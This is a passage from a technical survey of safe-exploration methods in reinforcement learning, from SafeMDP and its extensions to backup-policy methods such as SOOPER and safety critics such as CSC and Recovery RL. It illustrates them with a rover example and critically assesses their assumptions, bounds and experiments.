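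Now suppose the step from cell 2 to cell 3 is a small drop, which the rover can go down but not up. Cell 3 still passes the safety test and is one step away, but to return from it the rover would have to go through cell 4, which has not passed. Cell 3 therefore fails the return requirement, and the certified set ends at cell 2. The rover never measures g at cell 3, although standing there would be harmless.

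Even if a track led from cell 4 back to cell 2, the rover would have to establish that cell 4 was safe before going down the drop. Establishing this from cell 2 would take a reading of at least 0.9. The check depends entirely on knowing the dynamics, since a rover whose map showed the drop as level ground would go down it.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent passes only through states where g is at least h, and the certified set covers the whole safely reachable region, up to the accuracy ε, within a finite number of measurements. This region is the set of states that the agent would eventually add if it knew g to within ε in every state of its current set. On the strip, the region is cells 0 to 3 when ε = 0.1, but it ends at cell 2 when ε = 0.25, because 0.6 − 0.25 − 0.4 is negative.

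The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The set of states is finite, and the agent knows exactly where each action leads.
- The safe seed contains at least one state, all its states really are safe, and the agent can travel between any two of them without leaving the seed. A single state with an action that stays there is enough.
- The safety function g is Lipschitz continuous, and the agent knows L. On the strip, a designer who chose L = 0.8 to be cautious would keep the rover in cells 0 and 1.
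- The roughness of g, as measured by a norm that depends on the kernel, is at most a known bound B.
- The noise has an average of zero, whatever happened before, and its size never exceeds a known limit.
- The interval is wide enough, with β = 2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ) at measurement t. Here γ is the most information that t measurements could give about g.

The last formula makes the intervals very wide. With 525 measurements and δ = 0.05, and with B ignored and γ set to only 1, β is about 238,000, so each interval extends 490 standard deviations either way. The bound on the number of measurements is about 3 billion for the four reachable cells of the strip, with noise of up to 0.1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ again at 1. This bound doesn't include driving, and the rover may have to drive a long way between expanders.

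These numbers come from a worst-case proof, like the number of visits that R-max requires. The theorem shows that the procedure is sound. An agent that follows it does not overlook anything it could safely reach, and its errors can come only from wrong assumptions or the small permitted probability δ. The theorem does not give a designer a practical value for β.

The assumption of deterministic moves fails for a rover that skids. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* keeps the cycle of expansion and checking, but the agent now knows only the probability of each outcome of a move. A state counts as safe if g is acceptable there and the agent can reach it, with a guaranteed way back to the seed, through acceptable states only. Within the seed, the agent must always have an action that cannot lead to a violation. The designer must know the probabilities of wheel slip before the rover sets out. Like the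 earlier algorithm GoOSE, the method explores towards a goal chosen by another planner, so it need not map all the safe states in other directions.

### The Mars test

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in a simulation based on real elevation data for a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre cells. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the threshold at 25 degrees for extra safety. Since a slope may be safe to descend but not to climb, g had to apply to moves rather than places, so they added a state for each action between the rover's starting cell and its destination. The dynamics treated the terrain as flat, which made every move possible, so the only danger came from the unknown heights.

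The rover started on fairly level ground. To one side was a hill it could not climb, and to another a crater it could enter but not leave. Each explorer ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted an unsafe move. SafeMDP and the four baselines had these results:

| Explorer | Result |
| --- | --- |
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area with no unsafe move |
| No expanders: measures the most uncertain safe move | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
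| No return check | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety threshold | Crossed the rim of the crater and then attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after exploring for a while |

On this terrain, neither the safety threshold nor the return check worked without the other. The explorer without a return check stayed within the slope limit but still got stuck. The explorer without a safety threshold did check for a return path, but its map was flat, so the check found one from everywhere.

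The test fixed β at 2 instead of using the theorem's intervals. In the paper's formula, this gives an interval of 1.4 standard deviations either way, and a normally distributed value falls below it about 8% of the time. Turchetta and colleagues explain that this choice is meant to provide safety in each iteration, not over the whole run. At the theorem's width, a single height reading with the test's noise of 7.5 centimetres would leave an interval of about 37 metres either way, while the rover had to detect steps of less than half a metre.

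They also tuned the kernel, which they say was necessary at this resolution to get both safety and good exploration. They used L only to identify expanders, and the safety test relied on the Gaussian process alone, as in the quadrotor experiment. SafeMDP's lack of safety violations therefore shows that the procedure can work with suitable settings on one piece of terrain, but it is not evidence for the probability 1 − δ in the theorem.

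### SNO-MDP: safety first, then reward

SafeMDP maps the safe states but does not collect any reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) adds a reward r that the agent also has to learn from noisy measurements. Its algorithm, SNO-MDP, looks for the policy with the highest discounted return among those that keep g at or above h at every step. Wachi and Sui say their 2018 method for the same problem guaranteed safety with high probability but did not guarantee a good return.

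SNO-MDP works in two phases. In the first, the agent expands the certified safe set much as SafeMDP does, ignoring reward. In the second, it stays inside that set and assumes that each uncertain state offers the highest reward consistent with its readings. As in R-max, this optimism leads the agent to investigate promising states, but here it can't lead to danger because the agent plans only over certified states. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) had already used the two phases for problems without movement. Separating the phases also lets the second use almost any optimisation method.

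Wachi and Sui prove that, with high probability, the agent stays safe and ends up with a near-optimal policy. They make the same assumptions as Turchetta and colleagues about the seed, the dynamics and g, and a similar assumption about the smoothness of r. The agent optimises only inside the certified region, so missing a large reward at cell 6 of the strip would not violate the near-optimality guarantee.

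Mapping all the safe ground first can be wasteful. If the rover finds the highest possible reward at cell 1, it has no reason to find out whether it can enter cell 3. SNO-MDP has an optional rule for stopping the first phase early. Besides the certified set, which is based on lower bounds, the agent uses upper bounds to keep an optimistic set of every state that may still turn out to be safe. It then plans as though all of these states were safe. If the best plan stays inside the certified set, learning more about safety could not improve it, so the agent moves on to collecting reward.

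### Safe ground that changes over time

All these algorithms assume that a state, once certified as safe, stays safe. This assumption fails for a solar-powered rover near a pole of the Moon, where shadows move across the ground. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) extends SafeMDP to a safety function g(t, s) that depends on time as well as place. The kernel gives the similarity between readings taken at different places and times, so old readings gradually count for less. The method also uses separate Lipschitz constants for distance and time.

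Suppose now that g in each cell of the strip can change by up to 0.1 per time step, so the safe set can shrink. The lower bound of 0.5 at cell 2 then guarantees safety for five steps after the reading, but the lower bound of 0.1 at cell 3 guarantees it for only one. To keep a cell certified, the rover has to return and measure it again before the guarantee expires.

The return requirement changes for the same reason. SafeMDP checks that the agent can get back to the previous certified set, but some of those states may no longer be safe when it arrives. The agent needs a move into a state that will be safe at the next time step. Which states will be safe depends on a reading it has not yet taken, so Wachi and colleagues use a smaller set of states that will still be safe at that time even if g falls as fast as the Lipschitz constants allow. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian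 Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) changes SafeOpt in a similar way, counting a setting as an expander only if its upper bound also covers the possible change over time.

Wachi and colleagues ran their algorithm, ST-SafeMDP, on 100 randomly generated 20-by-20 grids without a failure. A version that treated the environment as constant failed in 36 runs, and one whose kernel left out the interaction between space and time failed in 25. ST-SafeMDP identified only 43% of the safe states, but it never classified an unsafe state as safe.

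In a second simulation, a solar-powered rover explored an area of about one square kilometre near the Moon's south pole for 15 days. The safety function was the brightness of the ground. ST-SafeMDP took no unsafe actions, while the version that ignored time took 17. ST-SafeMDP identified 24% of the safe states, only slightly more than the other version's 21%.

The lunar environment was favourable to the method. Wachi and colleagues had five images of the area and interpolated linearly between them to get 200 time steps, so the brightness changed more smoothly than it would with real shadows. They exclude hazards that appear from one step to the next and hazards that are either present or absent, such as cliffs and rocks. Like SafeMDP's test, both simulations used a fixed β of 2.

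### CoLSafe-MDP: a cheaper estimator

The cost of a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings, so ten times as many readings take about a thousand times as much computation. Murali and colleagues address this with CoLSafe-MDP. It keeps SNO-MDP's two phases but replaces the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a weighted average of nearby readings:

ĝ(s) = Σ K(s, sᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(s, sᵢ)

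Here yᵢ is the reading at state sᵢ, and the weight K(s, sᵢ) is zero if sᵢ is farther from s than a chosen bandwidth λ. The agent stores the two sums for every cell of its grid. After a new reading, it updates them only for the cells within distance λ, so the time per update doesn't grow with the number of readings.

The average includes readings from neighbouring cells, where g may differ by up to Lλ, so the half-width of the confidence interval includes a term of this size that more data cannot remove. With the settings used in the tests (L = 0.08, λ = 1, noise of 0.04 and δ = 0.05) and a grid of 1,600 cells, the half-width is 0.35 after one reading near a cell, 0.15 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred, and it stays above 0.08 however many readings are taken.

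Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never violates the constraint. Their proof requires a known L, a safe seed, known deterministic dynamics and well-behaved noise, but not the hard-to-interpret bound B on the roughness of g. Their experiments use the interval from the proof, whereas SafeMDP's test used a narrower interval than the one in its proof.

They also prove that the final policy falls short of the best safe policy by at most 2b/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate and b is the interval half-width at which the first phase ends. This guarantee is weak. Since b has to exceed 0.08, the bound allows a shortfall of more than 16 at the discount rate of 0.99 used in the tests, out of a maximum possible return of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

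The Mars test used a 40 by 40 grid of cells built from real elevation data. A cell was safe if its slope was at most 29 degrees, and about a sixth of the cells were unsafe. The baseline was SNO-MDP, including its rule for stopping early.

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certified safe states, as reported | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Violations | 0 | 1 |
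| Computing time, first phase (seconds) | 0.79 | 10.73 |
| Computing time, second phase (seconds) | 35.04 | 75.85 |

The first row cannot be a correct count of cells, because the grid has only 1,600, of which about 1,330 are safe. Murali and colleagues conclude that their algorithm finds nearly three times as many safe states as SNO-MDP, but certifying every safe cell would give only about twice as many. The number may be a count of something other than distinct cells, or an error. The higher reward is consistent with a larger certified set, but does not show how much larger it was.

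SNO-MDP's single violation is not strong evidence against Gaussian processes either. The table gives one figure for each quantity and doesn't report variation between runs, and Murali and colleagues had to use different settings from the original paper to reproduce SNO-MDP's results. On a synthetic 20-by-20 grid, neither algorithm violated the constraint, and both found comparable rewards.

The difference in computing time is the most convincing result, because it follows from how the two estimators work. CoLSafe-MDP is faster but needs more readings, as Murali and colleagues acknowledge, because it expands its safe set more cautiously. In the Mars test it saved about ten seconds of computation in the first phase. A real rover has to drive to take each reading, and a few extra drives could easily cancel that saving. The tradeoff is worthwhile when readings are easy to take and numerous, or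 when the onboard computer is so slow that the cubic computing time would bring the rover to a halt.

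## Unknown dynamics: learned models and backup policies

The designer gives SafeMDP and similar algorithms the dynamics, so they can predict where each action leads. A rover whose wheel grip is unknown has to learn a model of the dynamics. Its best estimate may be wrong, so to stay safe it needs a set of plausible models, all consistent with its data and prior knowledge, and must act only in ways that are safe under every one of them.

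Most methods learn a model that gives a predicted next state μ(s, a) and an uncertainty σ(s, a) for each state s and action a. A function f then counts as a plausible model if

|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β σ(s, a) for every s and a

This is the confidence interval from the previous section, applied to the next state instead of g. The model is well calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics stay inside the set throughout learning.

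Small errors in a model add up over a plan. Suppose each command moves the rover one metre north and also up to 10 cm east or west, because of a wheel misalignment that nobody has measured. The misalignment is the same every time, so after ten commands the rover may be a metre off course. A planner that treats the errors as independent, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, underestimates the danger. It predicts a typical drift of only 32 cm, because independent errors partly cancel. If the terrain also amplifies any deviation by 20% per step, the drift can reach 2.6 metres. The rover can correct its course after each command, but the planner has to verify beforehand that a correction will still be possible.

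### Two earlier ways to keep a correction available

A ball in a bowl loses energy and settles at the bottom. A Lyapunov function generalises this energy. It gives each state s a number v(s) that is zero at a chosen resting state and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers v throughout the region where v(s) is at most some level c, an agent that starts in that region never leaves it. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Turchetta, Schoellig and Krause used such regions for safe exploration. Their agent starts with a policy that is safe in a small region. Using a grid of states, it checks where v is sure to fall despite the model's uncertainty, and chooses the policy with the largest certified region. It then takes informative measurements without leaving this region, updates the model and repeats the check.

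Suppose a controller halves a quadrotor's distance x from the hover point at each step, apart from an unknown error of at most 0.1x² metres. The distance is certain to shrink if 0.5x + 0.1x² < x, which holds within 5 metres of the hover point. If flights inside this certified radius show that the error is at most 0.05x², the radius doubles to 10 metres.

The method needs a grid of states, and a grid with 100 points for each of a racing car's seven state variables would have 10¹⁴ states. Wendl and colleagues add that the method relies on someone resetting the system by hand at every time step.

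*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that keeps a safe plan in reserve. An agent using predictive control plans several actions ahead, executes only the first, and then plans again. Koller's agent uses a Gaussian process to compute regions that contain its future states with high probability, without treating the model's errors as independent. It accepts a plan only if these regions satisfy the safety constraints and the last one lies in a terminal set, where it knows how to stay safe. If it finds no acceptable plan at the next step, it can follow the rest of the old one.

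The agent must solve an optimisation problem at every step, which is hard for a car that needs 60 commands a second. Wendl and colleagues also note that such methods do not guarantee a good final policy.

### SOOPER's running check

SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, uses a complete backup policy instead of a reserve plan. It works in a CMDP with continuous states and actions and a budget d for each episode. The agent improves its exploring policy after every episode but keeps its backup policy fixed. The backup policy can perform the task poorly, but it must satisfy the budget under every model that is plausible before learning starts.

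During an episode, the agent goes through these steps each time it acts:

1. The exploring policy proposes an action.
2. The agent predicts the cost of taking this action and then following the backup policy for the rest of the episode.
3. It adds a charge for the uncertainty of the model along that predicted path.
4. It adds the cost it has already incurred in this episode.
5. If the total is below d, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over and stays in control until the episode ends.

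Suppose the cost budget is 5 and the agent has accumulated a cost of 3. It predicts a further cost of 1.2 and adds a penalty of 1.0 for uncertainty. Ignoring discounting, the total is 3 + 1.2 + 1.0 = 5.2, which exceeds the budget, so the backup policy takes over. If more data later halve the penalty, the total in the same situation falls to 4.7, and the agent may take the action. The agent can therefore do more as the model improves, although it never computes a certified safe set.

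The forecast of 5.2 applies only if the agent takes the proposed action, which it skips. The warning comes in time because the forecast at the previous check, which already included the cost of handing over to the backup policy afterwards, was below 5. Since the budget limits expected cost, a single unlucky episode can still exceed it.

The ideal charge for uncertainty would come from the worst plausible model, but finding that model means searching over whole functions, which is intractable. SOOPER uses an upper bound that needs only the predicted model μ:

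Q(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( c(sₜ, aₜ) + λ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖ ) ]

where the first action is a and the backup policy chooses all later ones. Wendl and colleagues prove that Q is at least the worst-case cost if

λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β/ν

where n is the number of state variables, ν is the standard deviation of the noise, and C is the largest possible cost per step or the kernel's upper limit, whichever is greater. With γ = 0.99, n = 7, ν = 0.1, β = 2 and C = 1, λ is about 7,200. An uncertainty of just 0.001 at one step would then add 7.2 to the prediction, more than the whole budget in the example, and the backup policy would almost always be in control. In practice λ is a setting. When Wendl and colleagues varied it in a task where a cart swings up a pole, higher values made the agent satisfy the constraint more reliably, and lower values gave better performance.

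### Training in a simulator that stops at the handover

The agent improves its exploring policy in simulations run on its learned model, where crashes do no damage. If the policy only maximised reward there, it would learn routes that the running check would interrupt on the real machine. SOOPER therefore ends a simulated run as soon as the check would trigger the backup policy, and gives the run a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the backup policy would collect from that point.

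For example, suppose the backup policy would earn at least 20 after the handover. A simulated run that immediately triggers the handover scores 20, and one that gets past the obstacles without triggering it and earns 30 scores higher. The agent therefore learns to avoid the handover only when it can safely earn more without it. The simulated problem is an unconstrained MDP, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can solve it.

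Wendl and colleagues tested a version that did not end the simulated runs. This version kept incurring high costs in the cart-and-pole task and a simulated racing task, while the full method triggered the backup policy less and less often.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode. They also bound the total reward lost over N episodes, compared with the best safe policy, by a multiple of Γ^(7/2)√N, where Γ is the most information the data could give about the dynamics. This bound implies convergence only if Γ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of N, as it does for very smooth kernels.

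The proofs require Gaussian noise, known Lipschitz constants, a known bound on the roughness of the dynamics and a well-calibrated model. They also require that, from every state, the backup policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy. This is hard to satisfy because the exploring policy may, for example, put a car into a slide that the backup policy never encountered in training. But without this condition, the check could block the best policy even if the agent had learned the dynamics perfectly, because the check includes the backup policy's expected cost from the state the agent would reach.

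### Where the backup policy comes from

A designer can sometimes write the backup policy by hand. For example, a rover on firm, level ground can brake and wait. But braking does not help a quadrotor in the air, and it may make a car's slide worse.

Wendl and colleagues mostly train the backup policy in a simulator. They randomly vary the simulator's physical properties, such as pole length and motor strength, and raise the cost wherever the varied simulators predict different next states. This makes the policy stay in states where the variations have little effect. The method works if the variations cover the difference between the simulator and reality, which the designer has to judge in advance.

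A backup policy can also be learned from recorded data. In a Safety Gym task where a point robot must reach a goal, the backup policy learned from 2 million recorded steps, with a penalty for situations that the data did not cover. The backup policy for a real model car learned from 25,000 steps, about ten minutes of driving. Those steps were collected by driving the car with the policy from the simulator, so the second backup policy depended on the first.

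Wendl and colleagues also tested separately the benefits of such a policy as a backup and as a starting point for learning. They halved the radius of the goal in the Safety Gym task, so the robot had to search harder for it. SOOPER used a policy trained on the larger goal for both purposes. An agent with the same starting point but a braking routine as its backup also satisfied the constraint, but learned more slowly. Two agents that learned their exploring policies from scratch had not converged after 200 episodes, even though one of them had SOOPER's backup policy. Most of the gain in speed therefore came from the starting point.

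### How much to explore

An agent that only follows the best policy it can certify may never gather the data needed to certify a better one. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by planning optimistically about uncertain dynamics and pessimistically about safety. In its first episodes, the agent ignores reward and looks for safe trajectories through regions where its model is uncertain. It then maximises reward, much as SNO-MDP does after its first phase. Under regularity assumptions, the agent provably stays safe during learning and finds a near-optimal policy in finite time. The performance guarantee covers only the final policy, so the agent may earn very little reward before then.

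SOOPER combines the two phases by adding a bonus proportional to σ to the simulated reward. The size of the bonus needs tuning. In the cart-and-pole task, the agent explored too little with a small bonus and earned less reward with a large one.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bonus with a minimum on the total uncertainty along a policy's predicted trajectories. Before each episode, the agent looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among the safe policies that meet this minimum. The minimum has no effect if the most rewarding safe policy already meets it. If no safe policy meets it, the agent has little left to learn safely, so it stops exploring and keeps the best safe policy.

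Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens after a finite number of episodes. The final policy is then close to the best one the agent could reach from its initial safe policies through a continuous series of safe policies. The agent cannot reach a better policy if every path to it includes an unsafe policy, just as it cannot reach cell 6 on the strip.

### Safety under a finite sample of models

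Vignola and colleagues also have a different way of dealing with the worst plausible model. Their agent draws M complete models at random and requires the policy to satisfy a slightly reduced budget under each of them:

J_C(π, fᵐ) ≤ d − Δ for m = 1, …, M

Suppose five models predict costs of 3.1, 3.8, 4.2, 4.4 and 5.3 for a policy. The average, 4.16, is within a budget of 5, but the agent rejects the policy because the fifth model's prediction exceeds the budget. After each episode, the agent clips every sampled model's predictions to the current confidence interval. If a model predicts that a command moves the car 1.4 metres and new data put the distance between 0.9 and 1.2, the agent changes the prediction to 1.2. As long as the true value lies inside the interval, clipping cannot move a prediction further from that value.

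The proof does not require the sample to contain the worst model. It requires at least one sampled model to be within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics, and the margin Δ covers the remaining difference. The number of samples that ensures this with probability 1 − δ is

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − p), with p = exp(−n(B²/2 + φ))

where n is again the number of state variables, B is the bound on roughness, and e^(−φ) is the probability that a random function from the prior lies within ζ of the prior mean. For B = 1, φ = 5 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 180,000 samples with two state variables and 1.6 × 10¹⁷ with seven.

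The margin makes this harder. It equals ζ√n·T²C/ν, where T is the number of steps in an episode and C is the largest cost per step. With T = 100, C = 1, n = 2 and ν = 0.1, keeping the margin to 1 requires a sample within 0.000007 of the true dynamics everywhere, which would make φ very large. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge the required number of samples can be large, but say far fewer are enough in practice.

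The experiments used Gaussian processes with 30 samples in two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. The agent satisfied the constraint in every episode and reached near-optimal rewards. A version that applied the constraint only to the average model violated it in both tasks. In the pendulum task, the agent also learned faster than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

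These main tests used a different sampling scheme from the one in the proof. Instead of drawing complete models, the agent drew a fresh prediction at each step. This treats successive errors as independent, which in the case of the misaligned wheel underestimates the drift. A separate comparison over five runs gave the following results:

| Sampling scheme | Final return, pendulum | Final return, cart and pole | Largest excess cost, cart and pole |
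| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete models from the prior, as in the proof | −190.26 ± 1.11 | −274.78 ± 1.21 | 0 |
| Complete models redrawn after each update | −195.62 ± 7.03 | −275.07 ± 1.05 | 0.0254 ± 0.0568 |
| A fresh prediction at each step | −185.46 ± 2.56 | −274.80 ± 1.21 | 0 |

No scheme exceeded the budget in the pendulum task. The excess in the cart-and-pole task is consistent with one run out of five exceeding the budget of 1.5 by about 0.13. The choice of scheme made little difference in these tasks, but both are small, and neither was designed to make errors accumulate in one direction.

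### Neural networks and a model racing car

Gaussian processes become too slow for larger problems, so both SOOPER and the sampling method have versions that use an ensemble of neural networks. The networks learn from the same data but give slightly different predictions, and the agent uses the spread of those predictions as σ. The spread tends to be larger where data are scarce, but this is not guaranteed. If all the data come from dry ground, five networks may make the same wrong prediction for wet ground, and σ is then close to zero even though the model is wrong there.

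SOOPER's theorem applies to any well-calibrated model that meets the theorem's other conditions. Wendl and colleagues do not prove that an ensemble is well calibrated, but they report that its uncertainty estimates were reliable in practice. Vignola and colleagues say that the theorems for Gaussian processes do not cover their neural version.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a racing car, in which the dynamics differed from those used to train the backup policy. The car's training simulator, for example, left out the interaction between tyres and ground. The baselines were SAILR, an earlier method that also switches to a backup policy, and two standard CMDP solvers that do not guarantee safety during learning. All the methods started from the same policy. In five runs of each task, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout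 training, and it matched or beat every baseline that also stayed within the limit. It also did so in a version of the cart-and-pole task where the agent received only small greyscale images, and when random disturbances of up to an eighth of the control range affected its actions.

Vignola and colleagues tested the neural version of their method, which uses five networks, on five simulated tasks. They trained five initial models on recorded data and ran each one five times, for 25 runs per task. The method stayed within budget in every episode and earned more reward than SOOPER. MBPO, a similar learner with no safety mechanism, violated the constraint in some tasks. The recorded data came from a policy that may have been unsafe, so the violation counts exclude any harm done while collecting that data.

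Both teams also used a remote-controlled racing car that receives 60 commands a second and has to reach a goal behind tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy at impact, so a hard crash counted more than a light touch. SOOPER started from the simulator's policy, roughly doubled its reward over five runs, and met the constraint throughout. The sampling method was first trained on 25,000 recorded steps, then ran for 75 episodes in each of three runs. It improved on the initial policy's reward and stayed within a cost budget of 15, which allowed minor contact with the tyres. A version that used only the ensemble's average prediction had higher costs.

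The car experiments show that the methods can work with delays and noise that no simulator reproduces exactly, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if all five runs of SOOPER were free of violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of a violation in a run would be 45%. With three runs, it would be 63%. Both papers plot averages over runs, which can also hide a violation in a single run. The ActSafe, SOOPER and sampling papers come from overlapping teams at ETH Zurich, so the comparisons between these methods are not independent tests.

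All three methods learn in episodes with resets and limit expected cost. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. list learning without resets and constraints on individual states as open problems. These are the two main requirements for the rover.

### How far safe exploration can go

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) requires safety at every step and studies the largest region that an agent can explore under that rule. It assumes deterministic dynamics. Its uncertain model lists the possible next states for each state and action. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which every state is safe and every possible next state has at least one action in the zone. An agent that takes only actions in the zone never has to leave it.

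A more accurate model allows a larger feasible zone, and a larger zone gives the agent more data to improve the model. Yang and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly finds the largest feasible zone under the current model, tries every state-action pair in it, and uses the results to rule out possible outcomes elsewhere. The zone never shrinks, and the model never becomes less certain. With finitely many states and actions, the process ends in an equilibrium where neither the zone nor the model can improve the other.

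All the agent's data come from inside the zone, so it can rule out outcomes beyond the zone only if the dynamics are continuous in some sense. Suppose a tested command took the rover to cell 3, and a similar, untested command could take it anywhere from cell 0 to cell 6, where cells 5 and 6 are unsafe. If the two commands are 1 apart and the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant of 1.73, the untested command must take the rover to within 1.73 cells of cell 3. That leaves cells 2, 3 and 4, so the rover can try the command if it can stay safe starting from any of the three. With a constant of 2.5, cell 5 is still possible, so the command remains forbidden.

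Removing every impossible outcome is NP-hard, because the agent must decide which outcomes fit together into one complete Lipschitz function. The practical algorithm only compares outcomes in pairs. It discards an outcome if some other state-action pair has no possible outcome compatible with it. This never removes the true outcome, provided L is large enough, but it may keep false ones and leave the zone smaller than necessary.

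In the first test, the agent controlled the position and velocity of an object on a line. The task had 6,355 state-action pairs, and the agent started with exact knowledge of the dynamics for 39 of them near the resting state. After eight iterations, it had explored the entire zone that would be feasible with perfect knowledge, without a violation. When it started with exact knowledge of only 15 pairs, it stopped after exploring 0.44% of that zone. In a pendulum task with the standard settings, the agent explored 52% of the corresponding zone after 14 iterations. Yang and colleagues could not tell whether it missed the rest because that part was impossible to explore safely or because of the approximate pruning.

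These tests used small grids, and the agent could start each trial in any state it chose, which makes it much easier to test a whole zone. A rover would have to drive to each starting state.

The value of L made the biggest difference in the first test, where the true constant was 1.73. With L = 1.90 the agent explored the entire zone, but with L = 2.00 it stopped at about 1% of it. Yang and colleagues advise designers to start with an overestimate and lower it until they get a reasonable result, without going below the true value, but a designer who does not know that value cannot tell when to stop.

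## Learning what is dangerous from failures

When a designer has no safe seed, no usable value of L and no policy trusted from the start, the agent has to learn what is dangerous from failures, either its own or recorded ones. These methods are designed to reduce the number of failures during learning, because they cannot rule them out.

### What a safety critic estimates

A safety critic is a learned function Q(s, a) that estimates the probability of a future failure if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. It needs only a binary signal c, which is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train the estimate towards

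c + (1 − c) · γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. When a rover drives off a ledge for the first time, only the estimate for its last move rises. On later visits the higher estimate spreads to the move before that one, and so on back along the route.

The discount γ determines how early the warning comes. In one navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ = 0.65 and intervened when the estimated risk exceeded 0.2. An unavoidable collision three steps ahead has an estimated risk of 0.65³ = 0.27, which triggers the intervention, but one four steps ahead has an estimated risk of only 0.18, which does not. A vehicle that needs four steps to stop would get the warning too late. A larger γ gives earlier warnings, but if it is too large, the estimated risk spreads so widely that it hardly differs between safe and unsafe states.

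### Why an ordinary critic underestimates danger

Cost estimates are noisy, and an agent that looks for the lowest one tends to pick an action whose cost has been underestimated. If ten actions each carry a true risk of 10%, and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the lowest of the ten estimates will average about 5.4%. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared critics' estimates with the average true cost over 1,000 episodes, for CPO and for a method with a learned multiplier. Both methods' critics consistently underestimated the cost in several environments.

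If the critic overestimates the risk of an action, the agent avoids it and loses some reward, but if the critic underestimates the risk, the agent takes the action and may discover the error by failing.

Gao and colleagues propose MICE, which stores the unsafe states that the agent visited under its previous policy and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It adjusts the weight of this cost by comparing the critic's estimates with the costs the agent actually incurs. Gao and colleagues report far fewer violations than the baselines at comparable performance. However, MICE can store an unsafe state only after the agent has entered it.

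### Conservative Safety Critics

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, build the caution into the training objective. Besides fitting the usual target, their method, CSC, pushes the estimates up for actions that the current policy would choose and down for actions in the stored data. For a critic that keeps a separate value for each state and action, one such update gives

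Q(s, a) = B(s, a) + α ( π(a | s)/π_D(a | s) − 1 )

where B is the usual target, π is the current policy, π_D is the frequency of the action in the data, and α sets the strength. With α = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, an action that the policy now chooses twice as often as in the data scores 0.5 above the target. One that it chooses half as often scores 0.25 below. The critic therefore overestimates risk on average over the policy's choices, but it can underestimate the risk of an individual action.

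Before each step, the agent samples an action from its policy and takes it only if Q is at most

ε = (1 − γ)(d − F)

where d is the permitted probability of failure per episode and F is the average number of failures per episode in the last batch. Otherwise it samples again, up to 100 times, and if nothing passes it takes the action with the lowest estimate. With γ = 0.99, d = 0.03 and no recent failures, ε is only 0.0003. If more than 3% of recent episodes failed, ε is negative and no probability can pass. In practice the rule will often amount to taking the lowest-rated of 100 samples, which brings back some of the favourable errors that the training objective was meant to offset.

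Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of failure after every update. It has the same trust-region term as CPO's bound, minus a term for the critic's overestimate of that probability. With their settings (γ = 0.99 and a trust region of 0.01), the overestimate must be at least 14 times the largest expected cost advantage to cancel the trust-region term. If that advantage is 0.1, the critic must be too high by 1.4, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They acknowledge that an extreme overestimate would leave the agent with no permitted action, and that the guarantee fails early in training, when the critic is inaccurate.

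"Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration" tested its method, CSC, on five simulated tasks, including a robot arm that had to push a block without toppling it and a four-legged robot that had to walk without falling. CSC had up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than earlier methods, with comparable or better reward. The average number of failures took about 500 episodes to drop below the permitted level, d, and quite a few failures still occurred even with d = 0.

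### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan and colleagues train the critic before the agent starts, on recorded data that include violations. The agent then uses a task policy, which maximises reward and ignores safety, and a recovery policy, which learns to minimise the critic's estimate. Whenever the task policy proposes an action with an estimate above the threshold, the recovery policy chooses one instead. The recovery policy is learned from the recorded violations and updated during the task, so nobody has verified it in advance.

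The task policy must also learn what its proposals lead to. If the rover proposes to drive east and the recovery policy drives it west, the stored record lists "east" as the action that led to the western cell. The task policy then learns that proposing "east" there doesn't help. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

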